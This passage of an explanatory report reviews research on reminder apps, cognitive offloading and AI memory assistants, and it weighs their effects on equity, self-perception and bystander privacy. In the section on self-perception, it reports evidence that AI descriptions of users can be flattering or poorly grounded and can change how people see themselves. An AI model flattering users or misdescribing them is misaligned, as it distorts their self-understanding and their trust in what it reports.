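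In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022), Scullin and colleagues studied 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, with an average age of 75. They randomly assigned each person to learn either a reminder app or a voice recorder app, then followed them for four weeks. To measure prospective memory, they set tasks such as phoning the laboratory on certain days, and participants completed an average of 52% of them. The reminder app group did better in the first week, and the voice recorder group in the fourth.

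Participants in the trial reported large improvements in their everyday memory. But everyone had an app, so the trial can't separate the effect of the apps from those of practice, attention from researchers, or hoping to improve. People who used their app more also did better on the tasks, even after the researchers accounted for age and initial cognitive ability. Using the app may have helped them, or more motivated people may have both used it more and tried harder at the tasks. The University of Texas at Austin describes a planned follow-up with 200 people, half of them from digitally disadvantaged backgrounds.

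Smaller studies suggest that a prompt at the right moment helps, at least in the short term. *Google Calendar* describes a trial by McDonald and colleagues in which 12 people with brain injuries used both Google Calendar and a paper diary. They remembered more with Google Calendar and said its timed alerts were the most useful feature. *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test of ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. With phone reminders, they completed more everyday tasks and spent less effort checking what they had done.

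*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial, in which 15 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment received Amazon Alexa voice assistants for 12 weeks. Another 15 received their usual care and weekly information emails. Each person in the Alexa group chose two or three goals with a psychologist, such as taking medicine or remembering appointments, and researchers programmed the prompts.

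Nine of the 15 met their goals, but the other group set none, so the groups can't be compared on this. The Alexa group reported a larger increase in their use of memory strategies, though the difference was barely statistically significant, and the trial found no other differences between the groups. Participants rated the system's usability at 56 out of 100, which the researchers call marginal.

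None of these trials tested a language-model assistant that picks up commitments from conversation, so they can't show whether people would be better or worse off with one. Tempo's week-long study did use language models, but Sapkota and colleagues measured how people rated its descriptions of their goals, not whether those people kept more promises. In the reminder trials, people chose what the device should remind them about. An assistant that made this choice for them could catch a promise that Maya never entered, but it could also make the mistakes that language models make on benchmarks.

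### Do people set too many reminders?

Intention offloading means creating an external reminder to do something later, such as setting an alarm or leaving a parcel by the front door. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) reports four online experiments on it with 1,196 people. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but had to drag certain ones, such as number 3, to a different side. They could either remember this or move the circle next to the correct side at the start, so that its position would remind them.

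People set more reminders when they had to remember three circles instead of one, and when interruptions made the task harder. Their unaided memory was also worse in these conditions. The task is artificial, but performance on it weakly predicted whether people remembered to claim small payments online over the following week.

In a later version of this task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. The researchers could test whether people used reminders too often by offering 10 points for each circle remembered unaided and fewer for each one remembered with help. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders should use reminders only if each circle remembered with help earns more than 6 points.

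People tend to switch to reminders too early. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) tested 164 people, half of whom practised without feedback. That half should have switched at 6.7 points on average, but switched at 5.1. They also underestimated their memory, predicting they would get 47% right when they got 65%.

The other half predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and then learned how accurate they had been. Their average bias towards reminders was 0.8 points instead of 1.6. The result was the same in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback didn't reduce the bias.

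Low confidence is one cause of using too many reminders, but Gilbert and colleagues also describe overuse among people who were overconfident after easy practice and praise. Paying people for good performance reduced the bias toward reminders, which suggests they were partly avoiding the effort of remembering. People also tended to stick with whichever method they had used before, even when free to change.

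In these experiments, the penalty for an unnecessary reminder was a few points. When an assistant sets reminders for Maya, she saves the effort of creating them but has to deal with the interruptions. She also no longer decides for herself whether she needs one. If the assistant knew how often she remembered without help, it could make that decision better than she would, but it can't learn this if it always reminds her.

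### When the reminder doesn't come

In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when people expect a reminder and don't get it. They had 320 students learn pairs of words, then decide whether strings of letters on a screen were real words. Whenever the first word of a pair appeared, the students had to press the space bar and type the second.

In the first session, two of the three groups could see the pairs at the top of the screen when they needed them. Before the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that the reminders would certainly appear again and told the other that there was a 50% chance. They then withheld the reminders from about half of each group. The table shows the share of words that students responded to correctly in the second session.

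| What students expected | Accuracy with reminders | Accuracy without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | – | 24% and 29% in two groups |

Students who had counted on reminders did worse without them than a comparable group that never expected any (15% versus 29%). Dupre and Ball call this evidence suggestive, because one of their statistical tests found only weak support for a difference. They found stronger evidence that the students had stopped thinking about the task. When the program asked what was on their minds while they waited, those who were certain they would get reminders mentioned the word pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who expected none.

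Reliable reminders still did far more good than harm. On these figures, people who fully trusted their reminders would do better on average than people without any if the reminders appeared more than about a quarter of the time. But an average may not reflect how important the forgotten tasks are. Gilbert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to set reminders for the intentions that would earn them the most. If those reminders fail, people may remember only the less important intentions. Maya might remember to buy milk but forget the tablets because she was relying on her phone to remind her about them.

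None of this shows that reminders weaken memory permanently. The students' task was short, and they may have done worse because they put less effort into learning the pairs or because the missing reminders surprised them. In another experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, people who had just used reminders remembered as well without them as people who hadn't. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people who fear "digital dementia" are predicting long-term harm from short-term evidence and ignoring the harm done when people forget things without a reminder. Ngai and Gilbert are a little more cautious, noting that heavy use of satellite navigation could weaken people's ability to find their way. Only a study lasting years could show whether relying on reminders similarly weakens people's ability to remember their promises.

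### Who is likely to get the worst help

Goal inference relies on patterns in people's behaviour, so it should work less well for people whose days have no clear pattern. None of the trials above tested this, but the earlier model of Maya's errand shows how it could happen. Suppose her brother, who works changing shifts, had made the same promise. He often passes the station for other reasons, so his turn towards it has a probability of 0.4 if he has the errand in mind and 0.6 if he doesn't, instead of Maya's 0.12 and 0.88.

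A different problem arises for someone who makes most arrangements aloud. Suppose a neighbour behaves just like Maya but leaves a written trace of dropping or finishing an errand only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for Maya. The table shows what the assistant would conclude about each person after the turn and a search that found nothing. All numbers are illustrative.

| Person | In mind | Forgotten | Dropped or done |
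|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Her brother, with irregular routes | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Her neighbour, who writes little down | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

If the threshold for a reminder were 0.30, the assistant would remind Maya and her neighbour but not her brother, even if he had forgotten. More of the neighbour's reminders would be unnecessary. The neighbour's assistant might also miss the promise, since people who rarely record finished tasks probably rarely record promises either, and much family care goes unrecorded. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots alone can't reliably show caring responsibilities, which is one reason Tempo asks about them at the start.

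The researchers also included someone's results only if Tempo had at least 500 usable screenshots, or roughly an hour of active screen time. An office worker can easily meet that threshold, but it may exclude someone who spends the day caring for a parent or driving a bus.

Such assistants may serve people with attention disorders poorly for another reason. Someone who often switches between tasks can leave one unfinished and still mean to return to it. The method in the patent application described earlier would treat a long gap as a sign that they had given up. In the example of Maya's pharmacy form, the abandonment score would reach 0.94 after ten other actions. An assistant using this method might stop reminding the people who most need reminders. This concern is based on how the method works, not on a study of people with attention disorders.

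In one study that Gilbert and colleagues review, adults aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory and did worse than younger adults even when both groups could set reminders. Another found that older adults set more reminders than younger ones, but fewer relative to their need. In a similar task, autistic adults also did not fully make up for their memory difficulties. An assistant that waits for people to ask for reminders may therefore help these groups too little.

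People with dementia may find it harder to use an assistant and to correct it. In the Alexa trial, participants responded to 29% to 100% of their weekly goals. The trials probably exclude people who would struggle more. Ghani and colleagues required participants to manage their own medicines and have an involved carer, and Yiannis and colleagues required a care partner, home Wi-Fi and fluent English. The results may not apply to someone who lives alone and has nobody to set up the device or notice that it has the wrong pharmacy.

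Good reminders could also reduce inequality. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which people with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, were better at remembering to do things later. This advantage disappeared when everyone could set reminders. Perhaps surprisingly, young adults in Niedźwieńska and colleagues' diary study forgot to do planned things more often than middle-aged or elderly adults. In *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, people with less education reported fewer lapses in remembering past information, but said the lapses they had affected them more.

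### How a description can change a person's view of themselves

A system can change how people see themselves by describing them, even accurately. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people practised the circle task and received truthful feedback in either positive or negative terms, such as "excellent work" or "room for improvement". Positive feedback made them more confident in their memory, though no better at the task, and as their confidence rose they relied less on reminders. In the same way, an assistant that told Maya every evening what she had forgotten could convince her that she was forgetful and make her depend on it more.

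The effect on behaviour isn't certain. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which false feedback changed people's confidence in their memory but not how often they relied on outside help.

Tempo describes much more than memory, including people's long-term goals. Some participants in Sapkota and colleagues' study found its statements about these goals strikingly personal, and one said it had correctly identified their sense of purpose. Another said that one version used words "that I would never use to describe myself if asked" but that they should consider using in future. That remark suggests a description can change how someone sees themselves, but the researchers didn't check whether it had done so weeks later. They cite other studies as growing evidence that AI descriptions can have this effect even when they are incomplete or flattering.

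An assistant can also base advice on a doubtful description of a person. The researchers built a coach that used Tempo's model. When one of them tried it shortly before a deadline, it said that the parts of life that grounded them were "being squeezed into the margins" and suggested calling someone back home. This may have been good advice, but the coach based it on laptop activity, so it could have said the same to someone who had spent every evening with friends, away from the laptop.

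One reply is that people can correct the description, as Tempo's editing interface allows. Another is that outside information can improve people's view of themselves. One participant, who often felt at the end of the week that they had done little work, found it reassuring to see how much they had done. Ngai and Gilbert's feedback also made people's predictions about their memory more accurate. But a statement about someone's purpose in life, unlike a memory score, may have no right answer to check it against, so a flattering mistake could easily go uncorrected.

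The risk depends on how much the assistant infers. To remind Maya about the prescription, it needs a record of what she promised, to whom and by when, but it doesn't need to infer what kind of daughter she is.

### People who didn't agree to be recorded

Even a record that simple contains information about someone else. Maya's assistant would store that her father takes a prescription medicine and depends on her to collect it. If it also kept the breakfast conversation, it might have the name of the medicine, why he takes it, and anything else he said.

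Screenshots can also capture other people's information. In Sapkota and colleagues' examples, Tempo recorded a user messaging a friend about football and exchanging news with family. The user could pause the recording, exclude an app or remove a screenshot, but the friend had none of these controls. Tempo also had two automatic filters. One ran on the user's computer and deleted screenshots containing details such as card numbers or health record numbers. The other estimated what the user would be willing to share, and might block a banking page if the user had never shared financial information. It didn't estimate what the friend would be willing to share, which might be very different.

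It isn't always clear that users have agreed to be recorded. Tempo's participants consented to having Google's model process their screenshots, and the researchers deleted the data at the end. But consent at the start may not be enough for people with dementia. Ghani and colleagues asked participants to renew their consent throughout the trial because their ability to give it could decline. An assistant that asks only once, during setup, could keep recording someone who no longer understands what it does.

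People have always kept records of each other, and few would object if Maya wrote "Dad's tablets, before six" in a diary without asking her father. But a microphone at breakfast records everything he says, not just what she would choose to write down. A company's servers may then process the recording, and the assistant can combine it with other conversations to infer things he never told anyone.

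Developers can reduce the problem by collecting and keeping less. ProMemAgent could do without audio much better than without video, but cameras record bystanders too. The assistant could also save "collect Dad's prescription by 18:00" and delete the conversation. However, it could then no longer check what Maya had agreed to, and in tests of PRO-MEMORY, keeping such evidence helped prevent false alarms. Maya could avoid much of this trade-off by telling the assistant about the errand herself and asking her father what he is happy for it to keep.
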